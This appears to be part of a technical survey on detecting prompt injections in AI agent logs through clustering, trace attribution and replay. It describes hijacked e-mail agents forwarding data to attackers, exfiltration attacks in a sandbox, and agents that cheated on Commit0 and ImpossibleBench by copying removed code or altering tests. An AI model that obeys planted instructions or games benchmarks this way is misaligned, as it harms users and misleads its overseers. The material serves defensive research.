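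The sum J counts every item equally, so small groups are at a disadvantage. Suppose 24 unusual runs lie near 250 ordinary ones, and k allows one more cluster. Giving the 24 their own centroid lowers J by (24 × 250 / 274)D², or about 22D², where D is the distance between the centres of the two groups. Cutting some other cluster of 250 in half lowers J by 62.5d², where d is the distance between the centres of the halves. The unusual runs get their own cluster only if D is at least 1.7 times d. Otherwise, J falls further when ordinary purchases are divided into, say, furniture and stationery.

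A larger k makes small groups easier to separate but gives analysts more clusters to read. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) uses the elbow method, which stops raising k once further clusters reduce J only slightly. Anthropic keeps Clio's values of k secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

HDBSCAN, the density-based algorithm that PostHog and *ProbeLLM* use, finds regions where many items lie close together, separated by emptier space. The number of clusters depends on the data, but the operator sets the smallest group that counts as a cluster, which is five items in PostHog's case. Items outside every dense region stay unassigned, whereas k-means would put each one in the cluster with the nearest centroid. Before clustering, PostHog compresses its embeddings from 3,072 dimensions to 100, because distances become less meaningful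 in very many dimensions.

Under PostHog's setting, five nearly identical hijacks could form their own cluster, but a single hijack would probably be an outlier. PostHog recommends reading the outliers because they often include unusual workflows and bugs. K-means can also put a lone run in its own cluster if it is far enough from the others, but someone still has to look at it. In one example in *Semantic Feature Analysis*, k-means divided 98 outputs of an access-control agent into clusters of 58 and 37 and three clusters of one output each, which the analysts treated as negligible.

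Which algorithm works better depends on the log. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well for conversations, which overlap instead of forming separate groups. Repeated failures with one technical cause, such as the login errors from Dar's revoked access token, are more likely to form the dense clusters that HDBSCAN is designed to find.

### Naming and checking the clusters

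At this point the clusters are only numbered, and a language model usually names them. Clio's model receives 50 random summaries from a cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart. In Taxi's simplest mode, the model receives a few steps from near the centroid and no information about the other clusters. A handful of hijacks at the edge of a cluster would then not affect its name, and an analyst scanning the names would miss them.

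Dar therefore has a second mode in which an agent treats each cluster as provisional. The agent reads items from the cluster's core and edge, compares the distinctive words and checks how similar the members are. If the items at the edge describe a different activity from those at the core, it splits the cluster. If the centroids of two clusters have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more, it checks whether the clusters describe the same behaviour and may merge them. It names the clusters only after their membership is settled.

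*ProbeLLM* adds successful cases to this inspection by pairing failures at the boundary of a cluster with the most similar case that the model answered correctly. With an e-mail agent, this technique might pair a hijacked run with one that had the same request but no planted text. Comparing the two would lead an analyst to the e-mail with the planted text, although two runs from a log will usually differ in other ways too.

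In AdaMAST, Cemri and colleagues test whether the categories are clear enough to use. Language models derive a list of failure types from a system's own traces. Four model annotators then label five held-out traces, and AdaMAST accepts the list if their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, reaches 0.75. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the annotators fall short, the program merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues stress that agreement shows the labels are consistent, not that they are correct. For example, all four annotators could label a run "sent message to wrong recipient" even though the agent sent the message to the recipient an attacker had specified.

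### Assigning new runs

Agents keep producing runs after the clustering is finished, and the operator needs a rule for sorting them. Dar compares four:

| Way of assigning a step | Cost per step | Coverage | What defines membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | Low, paid once for the embedding | Full | Closeness to the average of the cluster |
| Text pattern | None | Partial | Exact wording |
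| Small decision model | Medium | Full | A written definition |
| Large language model | High | Full | A written definition |

Assigning each new step to the cluster with the nearest centroid takes little compute and leaves no step out, but even a step unlike any before it joins an existing cluster. The first hijack in a log would therefore be grouped with whichever earlier steps it most resembled.

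Text patterns match tool names, error messages and other fixed wording. A pattern for supplier C's address would catch every later message to that address with almost no computation, but it would miss the next attacker, who uses a different address. Steps that match no pattern remain unassigned.

The small decision model receives a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns probabilities for those answers. In Taxi, the answers are the cluster descriptions and "none of these", so full coverage means that the model processes every step, though it may assign some to no cluster. The model receives only the step's text when it assigns the step. Without the user's request, it can't determine whether a step fits a definition such as "sends information to someone the user did not name", which would otherwise cover any address an attacker might choose. Dar calls this route experimental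 and has not yet tested it throughout the system.

A large language model could read the request and the action together and explain its decision, but it would cost more to run. If the operator changes a definition, either kind of model has to assess the steps again, whereas sorting by centroid or pattern takes little compute to repeat.

Fixed categories also go out of date, and new kinds of injection would then be sorted into categories that predate them. Dar warns that an old set of clusters can distort the view of new behaviour. Forge's language model can create or refine a category for each failure, and AdaMAST can revise its list of categories using recent traces.

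### An invented example: 10,000 runs of an e-mail assistant

An invented example illustrates the effect of the summary. A company's e-mail assistant has completed 10,000 runs, and 800 of them are labelled as failures. Of these, 24 are hijacks, in which a planted line made the assistant forward messages to an outside address. In eight of the hijacked runs the user had asked the assistant to summarise a newsletter, in eight to find an invoice, and in eight to arrange a meeting.

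The operator first has a model summarise the topic of each failed run. The embeddings of these summaries form three clusters of about 250 runs each, for newsletters, invoices and meetings, and a few smaller ones. Each large cluster contains eight hijacks, or about 3% of its members. If a model names each cluster from three randomly chosen runs, as in *Semantic Feature Analysis*, the chance that the three runs from a given large cluster include a hijack is about 9%. Even if they do, the model will probably choose a name that fits the other two runs, such as "problems with invoices", and the operator will miss the hijacks.

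The operator then starts again with the same 800 runs, but this time asks for summaries of what the assistant did compared with what the user requested. The 24 summaries of hijacked runs now all describe, in slightly different words, the assistant forwarding mail to an address the user had not mentioned. They make up 80% of a cluster of 30. In a random sample of three runs from that cluster, the chance of seeing at least two hijacks is about 91%, and the cluster's name will almost certainly mention forwarded mail.

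| | Summary of the topic | Summary of the action compared with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Where the 24 hijacks are | Eight in each of three clusters | All in one cluster |
| Size of each cluster | About 250 | 30 |
| Share of hijacks | About 3% | 80% |

Both cases use the same runs, embedding model and clustering algorithm, so whether the injections form a group depends only on the choice of summary.

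The other six runs in the small cluster contain no injection; the assistant confused two contacts with similar names and sent the mail to the wrong one. Their summaries match those of the hijacked runs, so an analyst would have to open the traces and look for the planted line to tell them apart.

The example also favors the method, because every injection had the same aim. Injections with different aims would scatter again. A privacy rule could also remove even a good cluster. Clio normally discards clusters with few conversations or accounts, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's results, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Under that limit, Clio would discard a cluster of 30 before anyone saw it, which is one reason to turn the limit off for safety investigations, as Anthropic does.

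The operator could have found the injections without already suspecting them, because comparing an agent's actions with the user's request requires no knowledge of prompt injection. The same comparison would be just as useful for finding assistants that confuse contacts. An operator can also ask several questions about each run, as Clio does with its facets, and cluster the answers to each question separately. Each additional question adds to the cost of the summaries, the most expensive part of Clio's pipeline.

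## What clustering has found in tests and in production

Clustering has uncovered broken tools, agents that cheated on benchmarks, and faults in the tests themselves. A brief search of research papers and vendors' publications found no case in which clustering first revealed a prompt injection in a deployed agent. The closest evidence is from a laboratory study of attacked agents. The study clustered averages over many runs rather than individual runs.

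### Failures in production

The broken search tool and the revoked access token are two of five cases that, according to Dar, users of Taxi came across in their ordinary work:

| What the cluster contained | Cause | Effect on the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that returned nothing | The search tool reported no match for valid patterns | Agents often finished the task anyway |
| Steps outside the limits of the task | The agent explored beyond the input it was told to investigate | Agents finished the task |
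| Repeated lookups of the same infrastructure fact | Each run worked out an unchanging fact from scratch | No failures, but thousands of unnecessary steps |
| Attempts to use a missing tool | Nobody had installed the tool in the agents' environment | Agents retried, then gave up that line of work |
| Near-identical login failures | Someone had revoked an access token | Failures in many unrelated runs |

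In the first three cases, agents often or always finished their tasks, so clustering only the failed runs would have missed much of the evidence. Most of the clusters came from Taxi's simplest mode, a single pass of k-means, so an operator may not need an elaborate pipeline to notice a problem that recurs as often as these five did.

None of the five cases is an injection. To check whether planted text caused the steps outside the task's limits, an analyst could look at what the agents had read just before taking them. If many had opened the same document, it would deserve a closer look. If they had read nothing in common, a vague system prompt or a tendency of the model would be a more likely cause. Dar does not mention such a check or give cluster sizes for any of the five.

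Companies that build similar tools describe similar problems. In the podcast interview *How to Find the Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (TWIML AI, 2026), the co-founder of Distributional discusses "lazy" tool-use hallucinations that his team saw in production and that standard tests miss. Braintrust (2026) lists outdated retrieved text, repeated tool retries, confident but unsupported answers and unresolved requests among the failures that can go unnoticed until someone clusters the traces.

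### Comparing groups of runs

Odd behaviour is easier to notice when there is ordinary behaviour to compare it with. Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, therefore compares groups of runs, such as those of several models on the same tasks. After summarising and embedding each tool call, it places the calls on a two-dimensional map where similar calls lie close together. It then estimates how densely each group's calls are packed around every point p on the map and computes a difference:

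Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_(h ≠ g) f_h(p)

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g at that point, and K is the number of groups. Where Δ_g is positive, the agents in group g make that kind of call more often than the other groups do on average. The map shows these regions in red, and a reviewer can click on a point to read the original call.

Hodoscope can also suggest an order for reading the calls. For each call, it multiplies a weight that rises with Δ_g by the distance to the nearest call already chosen, and it picks the call with the highest score next. The reviewer therefore starts in the most distinctive region and then moves to others instead of reading many copies of the same action.

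With this method, Zhong and colleagues discovered a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from software projects. The old code was still in each project's version history. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, one red region consisted of commands that searched this history, and in the traces the agent copied the code it found. After the maintainers fixed the flaw and repeated the test, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. The scores look like multiples of one sixteenth, so these smaller drops are probably two tasks per model and could partly be due to chance. But MiniMax-M2.5 lost far more, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it had to write the code itself.

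The maintainers removed the cause they suspected from the cluster, repeated the test, and measured what changed. The result confirmed their suspicion and showed how much of the score came from copying, which they could not have learned from the map alone.

Zhong and colleagues also used Hodoscope to find two known kinds of cheating. One was on ImpossibleBench, which gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating, for instance by changing the tests. The other was on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where an outdated test environment had exposed future fixes to iQuest-Coder-V1. Only 79 of that model's 4,006 calls searched the version history, but they formed a visible region on the map.

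To estimate the saving in effort, the researchers counted how many calls a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating:

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Outliers according to HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

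The published estimate is that the random order required 6 to 23 times as many calls as Hodoscope's. The HDBSCAN figures are optimistic because the researchers chose its settings knowing the right answers, yet it still did worse than random reading on SWE-bench. HDBSCAN looked for calls unusual compared with the other groups, but could not tell a single odd call from a habit that one group repeated many times.

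The estimate assumes that the reviewer already knows which group to look at. A reviewer who had no particular suspect among five models would have to read the most distinctive calls of each. The cheating was also fairly common, at 1.1% of the calls in the relevant group on ImpossibleBench. A reviewer reading at random would need about 91 calls to find a behaviour that common, but about 3,200 runs to find a hijack that happens once in 3,200 runs. Hodoscope could shorten the search only if the hijacks formed a dense region, and Zhong and colleagues warn that a behaviour found in very few runs may not form one.

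An operator looking for injections would also need two suitable groups of runs to compare, such as runs that read e-mail from outside the company and runs that read only internal mail. If hijacked agents forwarded messages, forwarding would be more common in the first group. It might be more common there anyway, since customers' mail often needs forwarding, so the operator would still have to explain the difference. If attackers had planted text in both kinds of mail, the difference would shrink or disappear.

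Hodoscope's summaries also make planted text hard to find. Hodoscope prompts a language model to describe each call in about ten words and its likely motive in about ten more, without summarising the content of successful output. Planted text usually arrives in that output, so nothing on the map would lead an analyst to the white line in the chair run. The message to supplier C would appear as a separate point, with a motive guessed by the model.

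Comparing agents can also reveal errors in a benchmark. In Dar's demonstration with four code-checking agents, all four gave the wrong verdict on 574 of the 2,737 warnings. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened about 120 times. Of the 574 warnings, 265 came from one repository. The agents often called its code vulnerable, and the code they cited did look exploitable, so the benchmark's labels may be wrong.

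### Clusters of attacked agents

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clustered the results of deliberate attacks. The underlying method groups tests mainly by which models fail them and only slightly by their wording. Among 1,253 difficult tasks from six benchmarks, 87% of the clusters it formed mixed tasks from different benchmarks, compared with 40% of clusters based on text alone. The method avoids clusters of tasks that share only a topic, but an operator would have to give the same tasks to several models to use it, because a log normally contains one model's attempt at each task.

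For the attacks, three models worked in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on software workflows whose final phase contained instructions for sending data out. Saban used one family of attacks called cognitive load, another that split the harmful action across steps, and a third that combined the two. The study produced 630 traces. For each combination of attack and model, Saban calculated how often a model judge reported a successful attack and how often the agent really ran the network command:

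| Attack | Model | Runs | Success according to the judge | Network command ran | Interpretation of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 100% | 0% | Faulty measurement |
| Cognitive load | GPT-5.4 | 90 | 73% | 0% | Faulty measurement |
| Cognitive load | GPT-5.4-mini | 90 | 96% | 0% | Faulty measurement |
| Split action | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0% | 30% | Refusal |
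| Combined | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0% | 13% | Refusal |
| Split action | GPT-5.4 | 90 | 77% | 92% | Compromised agent |
| Split action | GPT-5.4-mini | 90 | 96% | 98% | Compromised agent |
| Combined | GPT-5.4 | 90 | 66% | 70% | Compromised agent |
| Combined | GPT-5.4-mini | 90 | 81% | 58% | Compromised agent |

The clustering program received nine points, one for each row, with the two rates as coordinates. Saban chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which for each point is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A score close to 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart. The average score was 0.71 for three clusters, compared with 0.46 for two and 0.62 for four.

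In the first cluster, the judge reported success 73 to 100 percentage points more often than the agents ran a network command. The traces show that this happened because the agents wrote out the harmful script as a dry run or as pseudocode, and the judge mistook that for running it. The attack never worked, but anyone who relied on the judge would have concluded that all three models were highly vulnerable to it.

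Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the harmful step in most runs in the "refusal" cluster, and the judge reported no successful attacks. But the network command ran in about 13 of the cluster's 60 runs (30% of the split-action runs and 13% of the combined runs). An analyst who trusted the cluster's name would have missed them. An operator could easily miss similar runs in a production log by averaging results by model or by customer before clustering.

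The three clusters separate compromised agents from the rest, but they do not show that individual hijacked runs cluster together. Saban clustered averages over 30 or 90 runs and already knew which attack each run had faced. The separation also depended on a direct record of network commands. With the judge's verdicts alone, the cognitive-load and split-action attacks on GPT-5.4 would have looked alike, at 73% and 77%, even though the first always failed and the second nearly always succeeded.

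It is also unclear from the paper whether these attacks count as injections in the sense used here. Saban writes that the agent "is instructed to execute" the workflow, which suggests the harmful instructions may have been part of the assigned task. The published dataset has "skill-injection" in its title, which could mean the instructions were in a file the agent loaded. If the user's request contained the payload, the experiment tested whether agents refuse harmful orders and provides little evidence about how they handle text from third parties.

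### How broad a cluster should be

A cluster may mix too many kinds of failure to suggest a cause, or be so narrow that it contains only one run. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares broad and narrow groupings of the same 961 failures on benchmark tasks. The largest of eight fixed categories, incomplete work, held 264 failures. When the researchers' program grouped all the failures by proposed cause, those 264 were spread over 163 groups, and the largest group in the whole set held 11 failures.

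The narrow groups reveal much more about what went wrong. In one, agents planned a necessary tool call but never made it. In another, they kept researching until the run ended and never created the file the user wanted. Both count as incomplete work, but a developer would fix them differently.

To form the groups, a language model first describes each failure: the wrong or missing action, the stage of the task, the condition that triggered it, and the correction. The program embeds these descriptions and links failures whose descriptions are similar, with a model judge deciding some borderline pairs. Links can form chains in which A resembles B and B resembles C, although A and C have little in common. Every group K with more than one member must therefore satisfy a further condition:

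d_in(K) − d_out(K) ≥ μ

Here d_in is the average similarity between members of the group, d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside the group, and μ is a margin the operator chooses. If a group does not meet this condition, the program removes its weakest links until it splits.

With this condition and μ at 0.05, the program found 505 groups among the 961 failures, fewer than two failures per group on average. Without the condition, it found only 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures. When Huang and colleagues had a model sort new failures into the groups, a judge agreed with 91.8% of the assignments with the condition and 78.0% without it. But at a stricter margin of 0.20, only 38 of 665 groups had more than one member, which leaves little to compare.

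Two annotators accepted 90.0% of the narrow descriptions that the program had assigned and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions from other groups, though they assessed only 30 failures. Labels for broad clusters can be much less accurate. When Saban had a second model check an earlier set of 15 clusters, 54.7% of the sampled tasks fitted their cluster's label. The figure was 93.3% for clusters of arithmetic problems but 30.0% for the parts of the largest, most varied cluster.

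Grouping failures too broadly or too strictly can hide injections. In the invented log with 24 hijacks, a broad category such as "instruction violation" would mix them with many ordinary errors. A strict grouping could split them by circumstance, with newsletters in one group and invoices in another, and an operator who read the largest groups first might never reach them. ProbeAgent's descriptions partly address this because they include the condition that triggered the failure. If the model identified the planted line as the trigger, the 24 descriptions would become more alike. If it missed the line, it would have to give another trigger, probably a different one for newsletters than for invoices.

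### Testing what a cluster suggests

An analyst who has found a suspicious pattern in a few runs can check how common it is in the rest. *Insights Generator*, by Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), automates this check with several language-model agents. Scout agents read a sample of the traces and propose hypotheses. Each investigator agent then takes one hypothesis, extracts the relevant feature from every trace and compares, for example, successful runs with failed ones. It marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, and the final report gives the numbers and traces behind each confirmed finding.

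In one example, agents used Python to answer difficult academic questions. Of 112 wrong answers that used Python, 94 came from code that ran without an error but used the wrong mathematical model, so an operator searching for error messages would have missed all 94. The count measures how common this pattern was but doesn't prove what caused it.

Manglik and colleagues found that experts who used reports from Insights Generator to improve an agent raised its performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for those who used reports from the strongest alternative system. The researchers also tried four statistical methods, including clustering, and had a language model write up the results. In 48 rounds of comparison, a model judge never preferred one of these reports to one from Insights Generator. The clustering used 40 to 60 hand-derived features, so the result is only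 weak evidence about clustering summaries with embeddings. The judge also assessed the quality of the reports. The researchers report that the systems they compared detected a similar range of problems, and that Insights Generator stood out for depth and evidence.

The scouts can miss injections because they read only a sample of the runs. If 24 of 10,000 runs are hijacks and the scouts read 100, the chance that they see at least one hijack is 1 − (1 − 0.0024)^100, or about 21%. If they see one and find it odd, the investigators can test a hypothesis such as "the agent sent mail to an address that the user had not mentioned" on all 10,000 runs. Clustering can include every run from the start, but it leaves the analyst to come up with the hypothesis. An operator could use a small, odd cluster in place of the scouts' sample, then have the investigators count how often the pattern occurs in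 the whole log.

Counting failures is not enough to tell a hijack from a mistake that looks the same, so Huang and colleagues test proposed causes with new runs. They build "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the data, the subject or the output format, and run the same agent on them. Of the 119 proposed explanations that reached this stage, 48 were for errors that did not recur in any sibling task, and 26 were for errors that recurred only occasionally. Another 20 met the researchers' standard for a general habit of the agent, which required at least three siblings and the error to recur in at least two thirds of them. The other 25 had too few siblings for a verdict.

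An injection could mislead this test if the model that explains the chair run overlooked the white line and attributed the failure to the agent's carelessness with recipients. The sibling tasks would then involve several possible recipients but no planted text, and the agent would probably handle them correctly. ProbeAgent would classify the failure as specific to the original task, along with the 48 explanations that failed to recur. That would be correct in a sense, since only the original task contained the white line, but it would give the operator no reason to look for an attacker.

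Once analysts understand a failure, they can write a permanent check for it. In Taxi, the check can be a database query, a text pattern or a yes-or-no question to a small decision model. Analysts can also list past runs that are known to have failed, and Taxi reports an error if the check does not catch them. A company that had used clustering to discover the white line could search every later run for messages to supplier C without clustering again.

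### No documented injection in production

The lack of a published case is weak evidence about what clustering can do. Several companies already offer clustering tools. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, clusters production interactions by theme, and LangChain offers an agent that clusters traces to find unanticipated patterns. Their customers could have found injections without telling anyone, because publishing such a case means admitting that an attacker controlled their software. Public examples can avoid this admission by using generated data, as OpenAI's developer guide to finding patterns across many traces does with its business cases.

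The absence of a published case is evidence against the idea that companies commonly discover injections through clustering, but it is hardly evidence against a few having done so. The strength of this evidence depends on how often companies publish such cases. If clustering had revealed an injection at five companies and each had a 10% chance of publishing the case, the chance that none did would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 50 such companies, it would be about 0.5%. A brief search could also have missed a case in a conference talk or an incident report.

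Other explanations don't involve secrecy. Successful injections may be too rare in most logs to form a cluster, especially with the newest models. A security alarm or an angry customer may reveal them before clustering does. Analysts may also have seen a cluster of injections and mistaken it for something else, as they could with steps outside the limits of a task. They could also mistake a cluster of false alerts for an attack. Datadog advises operators to separately evaluate agents that judge stored output, because text that merely resembles an injection can otherwise set off unnecessary alerts.

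A controlled test could give better evidence of whether clustering finds injections than the lack of published cases does. Researchers could plant injections in a large log at a realistic rate and give the log to analysts who do not know what to look for. They could then compare how many hijacks the analysts find using clusters with how many they find in the same time by reading runs at random. Zhong and colleagues came closest to this when they counted the calls needed to find the first case of cheating, but the cheating agents in their tests were not following a third party's instructions. Saban had real attacks but did not search for them in a log of ordinary work.

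## Tracing and replaying a run to establish that an injection caused it

In the invented log of the e-mail assistant, the cluster of 30 forwarded messages contains 24 hijacks and six mix-ups between contacts, but the operator does not know this yet. To find out, an analyst has to trace each forwarded message back to the text that may have prompted it, then run the assistant again with and without that text.

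### Working backwards from the action

The analyst starts with the action that the user's request does not explain, here the call that forwarded the mail. They then search the earlier steps for the first appearance of each argument in that call, such as an address, a file name or a link. If the address first appears in the company's address book, the assistant probably picked the wrong contact. If it first appears in a newsletter the assistant was summarising, the analyst checks who could have written that text.

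This search is quick, but knowing where an argument came from does not show why the agent used it. Supplier C's address might also appear in its email signature, and an agent that misunderstood who should receive the comparison could have copied the address from there without any instruction to do so.

Looking for a source that the runs in a cluster have in common can also be misleading. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined a public collection of attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones had arrived in responses from services rather than in local files. But service responses carried the attack in 84.6% of the test cases they could label, so the 84.9% is almost no evidence about which source is more dangerous. Similarly, if 90% of the runs in a suspicious cluster had read mail from outside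 the company, the analyst would need to compare that with the share among all runs.

### AgentTracer: comparing each call with the request

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the backward search. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository. An instruction planted on the release page makes the agent register an attacker's access key, fetch the received e-mails, verify the GitHub account and clear its working memory. Between these calls, the agent continues the user's task. An auditor who notices only the cleared memory has no address or file name to search for, because the call that cleared it has no arguments.

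AgentTracer first trims the log to the part between the suspicious action and the last user request before it. A language model then reads the reasoning the agent recorded before each tool call and identifies the earlier content the agent was relying on. AgentTracer uses these links to build a graph whose nodes are the user's request and objects such as web pages or files. Each tool call is an arrow from the content that prompted it to the object it produced. Calls that serve the same aim can therefore form a path even if they share no data.

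The program also works out what the user authorised. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds a million dollars, and to send only the summary to an external auditor. A knowledge base adds steps that the request implies, such as finding and reading the file. AgentTracer then checks the type, target and conditions of each call. Sending the summary to anyone else would fail the target check, and sending it when the total was too low would fail the condition check. Retrieved content can fill in details only where the user allowed it. For example, "pay the bill in bill.txt" lets the file supply the payee and the amount, but not add tasks.

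Finally, AgentTracer follows the unauthorised calls backwards from the suspicious action. If the path begins at outside content, it reports an injection and the log line where that content entered. Otherwise, it does not attribute the action to an injection.

To test this, Yao and colleagues ran attacks from AgentDyn and InjecAgent and kept only the logs of successful ones, 356 and 936 respectively. They mixed these with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls from five months of work in a Codex environment (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent), and sampled 300 attacks from each benchmark:

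| Measure | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Correct log line for the injection | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Share of the malicious calls recovered | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Share of the reported calls that were malicious | 91.1% | 96.0% |

In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the right line in 94%. The best of five other tracing methods found it in 76%, and Codex found it in 70% when it read the logs directly.

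Many of the errors came from the language model, which sometimes misread the agent's reasoning or failed to recognise that two names referred to the same object. Agents also depart from their instructions without an attack. In 100 runs that contained no injection, AgentTracer marked 38 of 394 arrows as unauthorised. Manual review found that 13 were false alarms and 25 were real departures from the user's request. Yao and colleagues did not trace these departures back to a source, so the test does not show how often AgentTracer would wrongly attribute an agent's own mistake to an injection. For example, if an assistant misread a newsletter and wrote to an address printed in it, AgentTracer might report an injection because the path would begin at outside content.

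The test was also easier than an operator's task because every search started from a known malicious action, while an operator with a cluster has to decide which action to trace. The method depends on recorded reasoning, which many logs lack and which may not reflect why the model acted. Replacing the graph with the plain order of events reduced the share of correctly located injections from 91% to 74%.

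### Tracing without recorded reasoning

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) needs only the tool calls and results that pass through a network gateway. It uses normal runs to learn the order in which an agent calls its tools and the conditions under which it calls them. In a simulated clinic, for example, it learns that knee pain leads to a referral to orthopaedics. It would flag a run that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if the agent called the tools in the usual order.

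Using DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs. The published scores imply that it also flagged about 3% of the normal ones, or some 330 false alarms in 10,000 normal runs. It also caught 132 of 140 manipulated call sequences at a technology company whose testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a payload hidden in a public configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings.

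Such a flag identifies a run to trace but not the cause of the deviation. The benchmark's abnormal runs came from both unusual user requests and manipulated tool results, and TraceAegis does not distinguish between the two. In the chair example, the e-mail to supplier C would stand out only if the purchasing agent rarely wrote to suppliers.

### AgentTriage: a diagnosis that others can recompute

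Two analysts can disagree about the same trace, and a language model may give different verdicts if it reads the trace twice. In *AgentTriage*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore built a program that diagnoses a trace by fixed rules, without a language model. They call the diagnosis "replayable" because anyone with the stored events, the policy and the same version of the program can recompute it. This kind of replay does not run the agent again, unlike the experiment with and without a passage.

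Agent frameworks record events in incompatible ways, so AgentTriage uses an adapter for each of five frameworks (TaskWeaver, Agent Zero, LangGraph, Goose and Microsoft Agent Framework) to translate their records into a shared format with 13 event types. It links two events only if the record names one as the parent of the other, if they share a call number, or if the adapter noted that a value from one went into a particular argument of the other. Identical wording or closeness in time is not enough. AgentTriage follows the links back from the decisive action, compares the action with a policy fixed before the run, and cites the events behind each claim. It gives no verdict if required evidence is missing.

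In one test, an agent in Goose followed an untrusted request to write a marker text to a protected file. The marker appeared in both the request and the call that wrote the file, but the adapter had not recorded the text moving from one to the other. AgentTriage therefore reported the forbidden write but did not attribute its content to the request. Similarly, in the chair run, it could confirm that the agent sent two quotes to supplier C, but it could trace the address to supplier C's e-mail only if the framework had recorded that link.

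AgentTriage got the whole diagnosis right, with the required evidence, in 85.8% of 120 staged cases that human annotators had also assessed. A language-model judge with the same input and output format did so in 68.3%. About 3.6% of AgentTriage's claims lacked support. Its accuracy was lowest, at 79.2%, on TaskWeaver, one of two frameworks that do not supply their own call numbers.

AgentTriage relies on the policy, so it is less useful for problems that nobody expected. If the chair company's policy allowed the agent to send mail without restricting the recipients, AgentTriage would classify the message to supplier C as authorised.

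### Finding the passage in a long document

Tracing may lead to a web page of several thousand words, and the analyst has to know which of them to remove for a replay. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that first splits the text into segments wherever the embeddings of two neighbouring words in a sentence are dissimilar. A binary search then finds the shortest opening stretch of segments that a detector trained on fragments classifies as contaminated. The program sets aside the last segment of that stretch as suspect and repeats the search until the detector classifies the rest as clean.

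An injection can also contain material for the attacker's task, such as a text to be summarised, which does not look like an instruction. PromptLocate looks for this in the segments after each instruction it has found. It computes a score for the segments up to position j:

CIS(j) = log P(rest | earlier clean text) − log P(rest | earlier clean text + segments up to j)

P is the probability that a small language model assigns to the text that follows, given the user's instruction and the text listed after the bar. A positive score means the model predicts that text better without the segments, which suggests that they do not belong there.

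Jia and colleagues report that PromptLocate found injected text more accurately than methods that score each segment by its influence on the model's answer. Those methods need a threshold that is hard to choose, and their scores become less informative when the model does not carry out the attacker's task. But PromptLocate assumes that the document contains an injection and does not use any record of what the agent did, so it would mark the white line in supplier C's e-mail whether or not the agent had followed it.

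### Replaying with and without the passage

To test whether the agent followed the line, the analyst can restore the text that the model received just before the suspicious call. The model then chooses its next action several times from this text and several times from a copy without the suspect passage. The analyst records the proposed calls but does not execute them, so no more quotes leave the company. The estimated effect of the passage is the difference between two shares:

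effect = share of replays with the action when the passage is present − share when it is absent

One replay of each kind is not enough, because a model's output varies between attempts. The comparison should also stop at the next action, since runs soon diverge. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the option a web agent had chosen and let it continue. One step later, the original and altered runs made the same choice in only 28.1% of pairs, and they were often on quite different pages. A difference several steps after the attacker's instruction is removed might therefore have little to do with that instruction.

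*AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that checks tool calls before they run, deals with drift by keeping the agent's recorded actions fixed while it weakens possible commands in the tool results. If the model no longer proposes the call, the defence blocks it. An analyst who copies this approach has to check later steps for traces of the passage. Suppose the agent had noted after reading the white line that it would forward the quotes, then looked up something else first. If the analyst deleted the line but left the note, the model might still forward the quotes, and the analyst would wrongly clear the line. It is safer to restart the run right after the passage entered. This makes no difference in the chair run, because the forwarding call comes directly after the e-mail.

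The analyst can also vary the user's request. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays all four combinations of the request (original or masked) and the tool result (original or cleaned). If the agent still forwards the quotes when the office manager's request is masked, but stops when the e-mail is cleaned, the e-mail is the more likely cause.

### An invented example: 30 replays of the chair run

Suppose the analyst replays step 5 of the chair run 15 times with the white line and 15 times without it:

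| Version of supplier C's e-mail | Agent sends the quotes to supplier C | Agent does something else |
|---|---|---|
| With the white line | 9 | 6 |
| Without the white line | 0 | 15 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the line made no difference. In that case, the nine replays that sent the quotes would be a random selection from all 30. There are C(30, 9) = 14,307,150 ways to choose nine replays from 30, and C(15, 9) = 5,005 of them take all nine from the group with the line. The one-sided p-value is therefore

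p = 5,005 / 14,307,150 ≈ 0.00035

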